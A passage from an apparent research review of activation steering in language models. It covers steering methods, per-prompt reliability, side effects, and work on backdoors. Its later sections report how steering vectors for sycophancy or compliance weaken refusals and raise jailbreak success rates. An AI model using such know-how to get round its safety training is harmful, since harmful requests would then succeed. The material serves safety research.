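Another test supports the claim that the gain comes from adapting the shift to the input. Zhu and Khalili kept the trained quadratic probe but replaced its changing shift with the average over the training activations. Llama's true\*informative score fell from 20.4% to 13.5%, about the same as with a linear probe and well below the score with the mean difference. The quadratic method's advantage also varied by behaviour. For sycophancy, its effect on the model's choice of answer was about twice that of CAA when reducing the behaviour and about four times when increasing it, though all these effects were below 0.1 on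 a probability scale. For corrigibility, the methods were nearly equal.

### Rotations and random projections

A constant shift usually changes the length of an activation as well as its direction. Rotation methods keep the length fixed. To turn $h$ by an angle $\theta$ towards $v$, one can take the part of $v$ at right angles to $h$, scale it to length 1 to get $u$, and compute

$$h' = \cos\theta\;h + \sin\theta\,\lVert h\rVert\,u$$

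Rotating an activation of (7, 0) by 45 degrees towards (0, 1) gives about (4.9, 4.9). Adding 7 times (0, 1) instead gives (7, 7), which has the same direction but is longer. The next layer normalises the stream first, so its input is almost the same in both cases. But what the following layers add is smaller relative to the longer vector, so it can do less to correct the shift.

Zhu and Khalili tested two such methods, angular and spherical steering. In Llama-2-7B, angular steering had a true\*informative score of 18.8% and spherical steering 19.3%, compared with 18.8% for the mean difference. In Gemma-3-12B, they scored 17.6% and 17.1%, compared with 16.4%. These gains are roughly the size of the variation between runs. Zhu and Khalili also steered Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then tried to bypass the refusals with three attacks. One attack had a success rate of 0 against spherical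 steering and 9 against quadratic steering, although they describe quadratic steering as the most resistant to all three. Spherical steering had the lowest accuracy on school mathematics, at 19.5%, compared with 22.6% for the mean difference.

HiDRA maps activations into a larger space through a random projection and a nonlinear function, and adds the mean difference there. Differences that aren't linear in the original activations, such as a difference in spread, can show up as a difference of means in the larger space. HiDRA's small lead over Mean-AcT in the comparison of steered tokens is weak evidence for the method, because it came from only about 40 questions.

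### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small Qwen model

The best-replicated result for an input-dependent shift came from researchers who didn't set out to study steering. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics by editing its weights, without gradient-based training. Qwen often repeats the same lines until it runs out of space. Astra changed 0.016% of Qwen's weights, which raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, from 7.9% to 48.1% and tripled the score on a test of following instructions. Takehi and colleagues presented this as a new way of programming networks through their weights.

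*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes an edit that uses a loop direction $u$, computed from only four pairs of short texts. Astra wrote the pairs, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a looping version of it. The direction is the mean difference between their residual-stream vectors, looping minus productive, scaled to length 1.

Astra then edited the output matrices of the MLPs in layers 15 and 19. An MLP adds a weighted sum of this matrix's columns to the residual stream, and the weights $m_j$ are its inner activations for the current token. Each column $c_j$ points partly along $u$, and Astra subtracted six times that part from 64 columns in each layer:

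$$c_j \to c_j - 6\,(u^\top c_j)\,u$$

At each token, the edit to one layer therefore changes the residual stream by

$$x' = x + (s \cdot m)\,u, \qquad s_j = -6\,(u^\top c_j)$$

where $s_j$ is zero for columns that Astra left alone. The direction is fixed, while the size of the push depends linearly on the current activations. If the edited columns would have added 0.5 along the loop direction, the edit subtracts 3 and leaves −2.5. If they are inactive, nothing changes. The push can also have the wrong sign, because columns that would have added −0.5 now add 2.5 towards looping. Astra reduced this risk by choosing the columns that wrote most strongly along $u$ in looping text.

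In Astra's own trials on practice problems, the unedited model got about 9% right. Removing the loop direction from every column in the two layers raised this to 33%, and subtracting three times as much raised it to 48%. The final version, which edited 64 chosen columns, reached 55%, while an edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, argue that the edit is a special case of activation steering in which the strength depends on the context. They improved the result further by replacing $s$ with a trained "sensing vector" while keeping the direction $u$. They also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than the small model's real output. This is probably because the invented texts were matched pairs.

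Barry reached a similar conclusion by choosing $s$ with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. The constraints required a strong push on looping tokens and almost none on productive ones. With Astra's direction and only 8 columns per layer, this method scored 51.7% on MATH-500, compared with 50.9% for Astra's edit in the same test. With a direction computed from the model's own looping and productive text, it scored 47.8%. In the original experiment, Astra couldn't meaningfully improve Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. The edit seems to have removed an obstacle to an ability that Qwen already had, which fits Turner and colleagues' doubts that steering can teach a model new skills.

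Syed (2026) also reproduced the edit in *A Bias in Disguise* and measured 52.1%. The gain has now appeared in at least three sets of tests, but all used the same edit on the same small model, whose fault shows up as a consistent shift in its activations.

Syed's other results suggest that the push may not have needed to depend on the input. He trained a small share of the same model's weights by gradient descent on the model's own correct answers. The training concentrated on one coordinate in each of the first three layers. These coordinates are nearly constant, so changing the weights there is almost like adding a constant vector. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model matched the accuracy of an edit confined to those coordinates. With up to 32,768 tokens per answer, his strongest trained edits scored about 46%, below the 52% for Astra's edit. With only 4,096 tokens, they scored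 39.5% and Astra's edit scored 6.7%. Combining Astra's edit with a trained edit at half strength gave 62.2% at the longer limit. A constant push can thus prevent many of the loops, although Syed found his vectors by training, and an ordinary mean difference might not have found them.

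## How reliably does the shift work across behaviours and prompts?

Most of the effects reported so far are averages over many prompts. An average can be positive even when the vector pushes behaviour the wrong way on half of them. The invented numbers below show the effects of two vectors on the same eight prompts:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
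| Vector A | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Vector B | 4.0 | −0.5 | 3.5 | −1.0 | 2.5 | −0.8 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

Each number is a change in the logit difference. A logit is the score the model gives an answer before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference is the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour minus the logit of the other answer. An increase of 1 multiplies the odds of the answer that shows the behaviour by about 2.7.

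Vector A works on every prompt. Vector B has the same average effect, but it moves behaviour opposite to the intended direction on prompts 2, 4, 6 and 8, which are called anti-steerable examples. The model may still give the same final answer on such a prompt, for example if the logit difference only falls from 5 to 4.5. A vector unrelated to the behaviour would raise the logit difference on about as many prompts as it lowers it, so a vector with 50% anti-steerable examples does no better than chance.

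### Steering measured prompt by prompt

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to study this variation between prompts, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They applied contrastive activation addition (CAA) to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat on 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, most of which test a model's opinions, personality or attitudes to matters such as being shut down. For each test question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the logit difference as a function of strength. They call the slope of this line steerability, and they call a question anti-steerable if its slope is negative.

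Steerability varied widely from question to question within every dataset. In several datasets, almost half the questions were anti-steerable, meaning that the shift moved the model's behaviour in the opposite direction to the one intended. In some datasets, the questions formed two clusters, one of which was anti-steerable.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. The contrast sets were balanced so that A and B, and Yes and No, stood for the behaviour equally often. The vectors still worked better when the matching answer had a particular letter or word, such as B in one corrigibility dataset and A in one self-awareness dataset. Balancing removes the average difference between the letters from the vector, but it doesn't make the model equally easy to push towards each of them. This bias explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets, while in others most of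 the variation remained unexplained.

Datasets that were easy to steer in Llama were mostly easy to steer in Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mainly on the dataset, not the model.

### Transfer to new prompts

Tan and colleagues tested whether a vector still works when the prompt changes. They computed vectors from ordinary prompts, then added an instruction to the test prompts, such as "You believe you are not being watched by humans." The instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour and appeared either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions to the model.

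Steerability with and without the added instruction had a rank correlation across datasets of 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, so a vector that worked well on ordinary prompts usually remained one of the better ones. The effects still shrank on average, particularly in Qwen, which a rank correlation doesn't capture. Vectors also transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly with both kinds of prompt. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

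Raj tested a larger change by computing sycophancy vectors from questions about language-processing research and testing them on questions about politics, and the reverse. Steering moved behaviour the intended way in 14 of 16 combinations of model, subject and steering direction, and the effect was statistically clear in nine. Vectors with a clear effect on their original subject kept a median of 46.5% of that effect on the new one. Seven of eight hallucination vectors moved answers on TruthfulQA as intended.

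On new questions of the same kind, average effects are much more stable. Raj chose 109 combinations of vector and strength using one set of questions, and their effects on that set had a rank correlation of 0.945 with their effects on a second set. Random vectors of the same length had almost no average effect, so general disturbance of the model doesn't explain these results. The average can be stable even when many examples are anti-steerable, as long as the new questions contain a similar share of them.

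### Predicting reliability from the contrast set

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for signs in the activations that a vector would fail. They used the same 36 datasets and Llama 2 model as Braun's study of contrast-set size. About a third of all test questions were anti-steerable, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

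Their first predictor is directional agreement. For each pair in the contrast set, they take the difference between the two activations, $\Delta_i = a_i^+ - a_i^-$, and compute its cosine similarity with the steering vector $v$. Directional agreement is the average over all $N$ pairs:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{v^\top \Delta_i}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert \Delta_i\rVert}$$

Suppose two pairs have differences of (3, 1) and (3, −1). The vector is (3, 0), and the agreement is 0.95. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the vector is (1, 0) and the agreement is only 0.32. All four differences have the same length, but averaging cancels most of that length in the second case.

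The second predictor is $d'$, the distance between the two groups along the steering vector divided by their typical spread. Hundia and colleagues later used it to choose layers. Adding the vector moves most activations from one group's range into the other's if the groups barely overlap along it. When they overlap heavily, many texts without the behaviour already lie further along the vector than many texts with it.

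In his thesis, Braun reports that both measures had statistically significant rank correlations with the average effect and with the share of anti-steerable examples. The individual differences cancelled more when averaged in datasets that were hard to steer. They were about twice as long as the vector in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, these ratios would mean an agreement of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, respectively.

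Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models from three families and 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. Besides directional agreement, they used a signal-to-noise ratio that resembles $d'$ but counts the spread in every direction:

$$\frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

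Here $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_+)$ and $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_-)$ are the total variances of the two groups. They computed both measures at many layers and correlated them with steerability on held-out questions:

| Measure | Correlation in each model | All models, dataset effects removed | All models, layer effects removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Directional agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |

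The correlations mainly reflect differences between datasets when layer effects are removed, and differences between layers when dataset effects are removed. The measures therefore also help predict which layer will steer a given behaviour best.

Part of the correlation between the pairs' agreement and effect size may come from vector length. When the pairs' activation differences point in similar directions, less cancels in the average, so the vector is longer and the same multiplier produces a larger shift. Vector length is a less likely explanation for Braun's result on anti-steerable examples, because a longer vector doesn't by itself change the direction of the effect.

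Predicting which individual prompts will fail is harder. Braun's seven prompt formats mostly succeeded on the same datasets, but their effects on individual questions agreed much less. The effects of vectors built from five worked examples often correlated negatively with those of other formats. Whether a prompt is anti-steerable therefore depends on the vector as well as the prompt.

### Which behaviours resist steering?

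Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours in five categories. They computed each vector from 200 examples at layer 15, and GPT-4.1 rated the written answers from 0 to 100 for how strongly they showed the behaviour. The average rating was 90.8 for personality traits such as extraversion; 71.3 for undesirable behaviours such as deception and power seeking; 67.1 for stock characters such as pirates; and 51.4 for public figures such as Marie Curie. In the formatting category, double spacing was easy to steer and capital letters were difficult.

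The model could imitate the public figures when a prompt told it whom to play, scoring 89.1. Bas and Novak conclude that steering strengthens general tendencies but can't supply the specific knowledge an imitation needs. Their results support this only in part. In a separate analysis of how each category responds to steering strength, stock characters and formatting reached the highest peak scores, above personality traits. Only the public figures did badly in both analyses. The ratings also measure how strongly the steered text shows a behaviour, not how much steering changed it, so a trait the model often shows without steering can score well.

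Bas and Novak found no link between steering success and how far apart the two groups were (correlation −0.045). This seems to contradict Braun, but Bas and Novak's measure ignores the spread within each group, while Braun's $d'$ accounts for it. A gap of 2 is large if the spread is 0.5 and small if the spread is 5.

For a study of side effects, Ong and colleagues tested vectors for 67 behaviours, from concision to detecting harmful requests. They accepted a vector only if it significantly changed the judged score for its own behaviour in the expected direction. Vectors for 52 behaviours passed in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B, so between a fifth and a third failed in each model. The test measures the average effect, so an accepted vector may still fail on many prompts.

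### Multiple-choice scores and written answers

Tan and colleagues and Braun measured success on multiple-choice questions, where the score needs no judge. Tan and colleagues justified this with earlier findings that such scores generally agree with what a model writes. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, checked this for three behaviours by reproducing published CAA vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. Three language models rated the written answers from 0 to 10, and the researchers used the median rating. The table gives the average effect of adding each vector, with 95% intervals:

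| Behaviour | Model | Change in multiple-choice score | Change in rating of written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 7B | 2.82 (2.26 to 3.38) | 0.29 (−0.65 to 1.24) |
| Hallucination | 13B | 3.81 (2.86 to 4.84) | 2.72 (1.66 to 3.82) |
| Refusal | 7B | 2.80 (2.03 to 3.56) | −0.36 (−0.96 to 0.04) |
| Refusal | 13B | 3.76 (2.90 to 4.70) | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.44) |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 (−1.17 to 0.58) | 1.74 (1.00 to 2.55) |
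| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 (−1.25 to −0.08) | 0.49 (−0.04 to 1.13) |

The two columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the direction and clarity of the effects are comparable. Only hallucination in the 13B model clearly increases on both measures. The refusal vectors work well on multiple choice and the sycophancy vectors don't work at all, but the written answers suggest the reverse.

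Raj found a similar problem with refusal in newer models. Subtracting the vector lowered the average refusal rating from 2.62 to 2.25 on a scale of 0 to 4, but adding it also lowered the rating slightly, to 2.51. Im and Li are more optimistic. They conclude that findings from multiple-choice tests carry over to written answers, because the mean difference was the best kind of vector for most behaviours in both settings. But the same kind of vector could be the best in both settings and still have a much weaker effect in one of them.

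A vector can also score well on multiple-choice questions by pushing the model towards a letter rather than a meaning. Gao and colleagues built vectors from questions about whether an action is taboo, normal or expected in a given setting, with these answers always labelled A, B and C respectively. When they reassigned the letters but kept the same vectors, the vectors pushed the model towards the old letter more than the intended meaning under all five new assignments. The fixed order had confounded letter with meaning, so a test in that order would have counted the whole effect as a success. On another dataset, about whether actions are bad, acceptable or good, the vectors mostly pushed the model towards the intended meaning. The shift towards the old letters almost vanished when the researchers computed the vectors from activations saved before the model had read the answer options.

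Written answers avoid this problem but need a judge. To check their three model judges, Gao and colleagues asked two people to rate 180 of the answers without knowing which came from a steered model, and a third person settled large disagreements. The judges' median rating had a correlation of 0.93 with the human scores, as high as that between the two people. Agreement was weaker for refusal, where the rank correlation was 0.65. Raj didn't compare his judge with human raters. Ong and colleagues compared theirs with a second model from another family and got a rank correlation of 0.93, but two models can share mistakes.

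Even a generally accurate judge can misjudge damaged text. Hundia and colleagues warn that strong steering often produces nonsense, which a judge may count as hallucination even though the steering has failed. They therefore had the judge rate the answers on a second scale too.

### Why does steering fail for some behaviours?

Steering may fail on some prompts because the shift is too weak. According to *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering failed on about a quarter of prompts at ordinary strengths. A multiplier of 8 almost always changed the logit difference on these prompts, but the text often became incoherent or went off topic, so a stronger shift can improve the score without giving usable control.

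Steering may also fail because researchers chose the wrong layer. Tan and colleagues tested this by repeating their search over layers for the datasets with the worst results. The best layer stayed the same for almost all of them, so the choice of layer doesn't explain those failures, but it may explain others. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, some concepts were present in the activations, but steering had no effect on them until layer 22 in Gemma-2-2B and layer 13 in OLMo. Bas and Novak steered every behaviour at one layer, and Ong and colleagues used one layer per model, which was layer 13 for Qwen2.5-7B. In Raj's search, the best layers for the instruction-tuned version of that model were 17 to 19. Raj tested different behaviours from Ong and colleagues, but some of the 20 vectors that failed in Qwen might have worked at a later layer.

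Braun prefers a third explanation, that the model doesn't represent some behaviours as a single direction. The activation differences then point in different directions for different pairs, so no fixed vector works for all of them. His evidence is that changing the prompt format didn't make the hard-to-steer behaviours easier to steer. But all seven formats used the same questions. If those questions captured a behaviour poorly, or mixed several behaviours under one name, steering would work poorly in every format. The same flaws could explain why Llama and Qwen agree, because both models received the same datasets. Braun and colleagues mention unsuitable contrast data as an alternative explanation.

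Low directional agreement isn't conclusive either. Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations by adding up known directions, one of which represented the behaviour. Agreement varied even though every feature was linear, and it had a rank correlation of 0.90 with how closely the mean difference matched the true direction. Low agreement can therefore come from other features that differ within the pairs. More pairs would average out random differences, but Braun's vectors were already stable with 250 pairs. Consistent differences, such as a confound, would remain even with more pairs.

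Braun also found that trained classifiers could separate the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is weak evidence that a suitable direction exists and the mean difference misses it, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he had used for training. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and with more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can separate almost any two groups, even randomly labelled ones.

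A more direct test would be to write new contrast questions for a behaviour that steering fails to change, then compute a new vector from them for the same model and layer. If the new vector worked on the old test questions, the original contrast set was the problem. If several carefully matched sets all failed, it would become more likely that the model represents the behaviour non-linearly.

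## What else changes when one behaviour is steered?

A vector that makes a model more thorough may also make it wordier, less cautious or more willing to help with harmful requests. Most studies look for such side effects in a few behaviours chosen in advance, but Ong and colleagues steered 67 behaviours one at a time and rated the answers on all 67 each time.

### A matrix of side effects

The behaviours cover coding, research, tutoring, customer support, creative writing, safety and an assistant's general conduct. A side effect can appear only if a prompt is able to elicit it, so the researchers used 96 prompts of six kinds, including ambiguous requests such as "Book me a flight", angry complaints and borderline harmful questions.

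For each vector, they first found the widest range of strengths at which answers did not become too repetitive and the unsteered model's perplexity on them rose by no more than 20%. They then generated four answers per prompt at each of five strengths within that range, for a total of 1,920 answers per behaviour and about 128,000 per model. A larger model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every answer on every behaviour, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

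For each prompt $p$, they fitted a line to the rating of behaviour $j$ against the strength with which they steered behaviour $i$. If $\beta_{ijp}$ is the slope of that line and $w_i$ is the width of the range, the side effect is

$$\Delta_{ij} = w_i \cdot \frac{1}{96}\sum_{p=1}^{96}\beta_{ijp}$$

This is the change in rating between the most negative and most positive steering strengths, so adding the vector to an unsteered model produces roughly half of it.

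Side effects were common. After a correction for the thousands of tests, 33% of the pairs showed a significant effect in Gemma-3-4B, 49% in Gemma-3-12B and 50% in Qwen2.5-7B. Steering one behaviour changed 22 to 33 others on average. These are some of the strongest effects in Gemma-3-4B:

| Steered behaviour | Behaviour that also changed | Change in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining policies clearly | Taking the initiative | +1.09 |
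| Giving minimal answers | Giving examples | −0.92 |
| Making code more secure | Taking the initiative | +0.92 |
| Using analogies | Keeping things simple for novices | +0.89 |
| Explaining policies clearly | Writing punchy copy | −0.89 |

Most effects were much smaller, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points among the significant ones. The study could not reliably detect changes below about 0.1, so it may have missed weak effects. In a small control test, steering in random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. Disturbing the model in general therefore doesn't explain the effects in the matrix.

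### Elaboration against terseness

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in the matrix. Vectors that made a model take more initiative also tended to make it give more examples and more step-by-step help, and to make it less brief and punchy. Other vectors did the reverse. Such a pattern has the form

$$\Delta_{ij} \approx a_i\,b_j$$

where $a_i$ is how much vector $i$ makes the model elaborate, and $b_j$ is how much elaboration raises the rating of behaviour $j$. If a vector has an $a$ of 0.5 and example-giving has a $b$ of 0.8, the predicted side effect is 0.4.

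Ong and colleagues found little evidence that the pattern comes from the judge giving longer answers higher ratings on many behaviours at once. When the judge rated unsteered answers on the same 67 behaviours, the strongest pattern explained only 9 to 10% of the variance. Answer length alone explained at most 19% of the matrix. The pattern remained at least as dominant after they removed the judge's usual response to length from the ratings.

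A researcher who steers almost any behaviour should therefore check whether the answers have become more or less elaborate. That check isn't enough, because this pattern accounted for less than half of the change in 43 to 50% of the significant effects. Effects on safety behaviours were largely separate from the pattern in the two Gemma models, but in Qwen they mostly followed it.

### Why similar vectors don't predict similar effects

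Measuring how every steering vector affects every behaviour takes a lot of computation. The usual shortcut is to compute the cosine similarity between two vectors, on the assumption that vectors pointing in similar directions have similar effects.

Steering behaviour A can affect behaviour B differently from how steering B affects A. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects in both directions, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite signs. When the prompt set was randomly split in half, the signs were the same in both halves for 95 to 100% of such pairs, so they weren't due to chance.

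Cosine similarity can't reproduce this, because it is the same in both directions:

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = \cos(v_j, v_i)$$

Cosine similarity gives one prediction for both effects in a pair, so when the effects have opposite signs, it must get at least one of them wrong. Plain cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects on behaviours left out when fitting the predictions. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but this figure is inflated because the researchers picked the best version for each model after seeing the results.

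### Forecasting side effects from unsteered text

Ong and colleagues' own forecast treats the steered behaviour and the affected one differently. It has four steps:

1. Collect 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered answers, have the judge rate them on all the behaviours, and save the activations at the steering layer and at another layer four or five layers later.
2. For each behaviour $j$, train a linear probe $r_j$ that predicts the rating from the later activation.
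3. Fit a matrix $W$ that predicts the later activation from the earlier one.
4. Forecast the effect of vector $v_i$ on behaviour $j$ as

$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i)^\top r_j$$

The matrix estimates the shift at the later layer, and the probe estimates the resulting change in the rating. Because $v_i$ and $r_j$ have different roles, the predicted effect of steering A on B can differ from the predicted effect of steering B on A.

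Suppose each activation consists of two numbers and $W$ leaves them unchanged. Thoroughness has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −0.5). Disclosing uncertainty has the vector (0, 1) and the probe (0.5, 1). Steering towards thoroughness then changes the uncertainty score by (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty changes the thoroughness score by (0, 1) · (1, −0.5) = −0.5. The cosine similarity between the two vectors is zero because they are at right angles, so a prediction based on it would be that steering towards one behaviour doesn't change the other's score.

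The researchers tested the forecast on each steered behaviour in turn, without using any of its measured side effects. The table gives the average rank correlation between predicted and measured effects:

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probes alone, without $W$ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Full forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
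| Probes applied to the real shift | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Copying the effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The last two methods need steered text, so they aren't true forecasts. Replacing the predicted shift with the real one barely helps, which suggests that most of the error comes from the probes. The table covers only the 37 to 46 behaviours that the probes could recognise reliably. With all 67 behaviours, the full forecast's correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30.

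The forecast does better on the direction of the largest predicted effects. Among the top tenth, it got the sign right 68% of the time in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen. Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. But cosine similarity got 66%, 75% and 67% on its own top tenth, and the study found no clear difference between the two methods. Cosine similarity probably does well here because its top tenth contains the most similar and most opposed vectors, where it should be most informative. The forecast's clearer advantages are that it ranks the other effects better and covers behaviours with no working vector.

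Some behaviours change easily whatever a researcher steers, so a behaviour's average change under other vectors is a better guide to the largest side effects than either method. When this average was used to pick the five behaviours most at risk from a new vector, 42 to 54% of the picks were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25 to 34% for the forecast. A researcher who has already measured other vectors could use these averages to decide which behaviours to test, and the forecast to estimate which way each will move.

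### How far to trust the ratings

The whole matrix depends on one judge model. A second judge largely agreed with it on a subset of answers, but the human check was limited. The only human rater was one of the researchers, who corrected ratings drafted by a language model. On 15 behaviours with 20 test answers each, the rank correlation between the human-corrected ratings and the judge's ranged from 0.30 to 1.00, and only four behaviours reached the 0.70 threshold the researchers had set in advance.

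The study also used the judge's ratings to train the probes. If the judge rates text as more thorough just because it is longer, the probes will learn the same error, and the forecast will look more accurate than it is. The evidence that steering changes many features of the text at once is stronger than the evidence that each of the 67 labels describes what changed.

### Costs to ability and fluency

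A steered model may also lose knowledge, reasoning ability or fluency. *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026) cites Stickland and colleagues (2024) among the early evidence that adding vectors disturbs a model's activations enough to harm its fluency and general abilities.

Later measurements vary widely. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, applied contrastive activation addition (CAA) to six models and tested three of the vectors on MMLU, the set of exam questions, at strengths of −1.5 and 1.5:

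| Model | Accuracy without steering | Range over the six steered settings |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| Llama 7B | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% |

Llama lost 3.6 to 8.5 points in every setting, although the researchers describe the scores as virtually unchanged. Gemma's score stayed constant, but it started at 22%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the test could not show whether steering harmed the model. Qwen 7B started well below the smaller Qwen 3B, and one vector raised its score by 12 points. Steering is unlikely to have added that much knowledge, so the test may partly have measured whether the model gave its answer in the expected format.

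Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, found smaller losses. They steered three models with five methods and measured the effects on 18 datasets. Some of the methods add a mean difference, while others remove that direction from the activations. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 percentage points on average. The largest changes were in social behaviours, such as flattering users or prolonging conversations, and in moral and political judgements. Steering against hallucination moved political views to the left in Gemma-2-2B and to the right in Llama-3.1-8B.

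The effect on reasoning was small partly because Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength at which the average KL divergence on ordinary instructions exceeded 0.1. Without this filter, the vectors often worked better on their targets, but overall side effects often more than doubled.

Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) that multiple-choice tests can also miss damage to written answers. They steered 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters to try to switch off backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. A direction from a probe worked no better than random ones, and they found no single shift that disabled the backdoor in every model of a family and left the models usable. Building the direction from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't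 know its trigger.

A multiple-choice test may miss such damage because the model answers with only one token, and the correct letter can remain more probable than the others even if the model can no longer write a coherent paragraph. Raj's results are consistent with this, since his vectors reduced accuracy more on written mathematics problems than on multiple-choice tests.

### Refusal of harmful requests

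Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but adding a steering vector meant for another purpose can make them less likely to refuse. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Some tests use plain requests, while others use requests worded to get around a refusal.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues computed vectors for nine behaviours, such as sycophancy, openness and concern for short-term rewards, and tested them on 100 harmful requests. When the requests were worded plainly, steering usually changed the share that succeeded by less than 15 percentage points. When they were worded adversarially, it raised that share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the model and the vector. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the success rate. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered it, but also made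 the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests, so a lower rate doesn't by itself mean better judgement.

Ong and colleagues cite several studies, including *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025), as showing that steering can compromise safety. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that refusal weakened in Llama and Gemma models when they were steered with vectors built from harmless data to make a model more compliant or format its output for other software. With such a vector in place, adaptive attacks succeeded up to 99% of the time. The paper attributes this to steering making the model less likely to begin its answer with the usual opening words of a refusal. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B to stop contradicting the text it had been given, it also became more likely to answer harmful requests.

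Li, Fastowski and colleagues examined the refusal direction as a possible cause. This direction is the mean activation over harmful requests minus the mean over harmless ones. Vectors pointing against it tended to raise the attack success rate, while those pointing along it tended to lower the rate. For one adversarial wording, cosine similarity with the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in attack success rate between vectors in all but the smallest of the six models. Each model contributed only nine vectors.

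They then removed the overlap before steering. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

$$v^{*} = v - (\hat r^\top v)\,\hat r$$

The correction removes the part of the steering vector that lies along the refusal direction. For a vector (3, −4) and a refusal direction (0, 1), this leaves (3, 0). In the models larger than 3 billion parameters, the correction removed only 15 to 25% of the effect on refusal, but it should have removed most of it if the overlap were the whole cause. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may partly restore what the correction took out. Overlap with the refusal direction may therefore be a good warning sign without being the main cause.

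Studies disagree about whether a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicts its effect on refusal. In Gemma-3-4B, Ong and colleagues found correlations of only 0.01 to 0.24. Li, Fastowski and colleagues found a strong relationship for both adversarially worded and plain harmful requests, so adversarial wording can't explain the disagreement. The type of request may still matter, because Ong and colleagues used borderline requests, many of which a model should answer. The choice of vectors may matter too, because the nine that Li, Fastowski and colleagues tested fell into two clusters, one for and one against refusal, which makes a correlation easier to see. Until someone tests both sets of vectors on the same requests, a low similarity to the refusal direction is no evidence that a vector is safe.

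### Repairing a vector's effect on refusal

Li and Kasneci use the same correction formula, but learn the direction $\hat r$ by gradient descent instead of using the standard refusal direction. They train it to make the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as often as the unsteered one, behave as it did with the original vector on prompts about the steered behaviour, and refuse no more harmless requests than before.

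They tested three behaviours that are easy to steer: corrigibility, power seeking and self-awareness. The table gives the average attack success rate over plain requests and six adversarial methods:

| Condition | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
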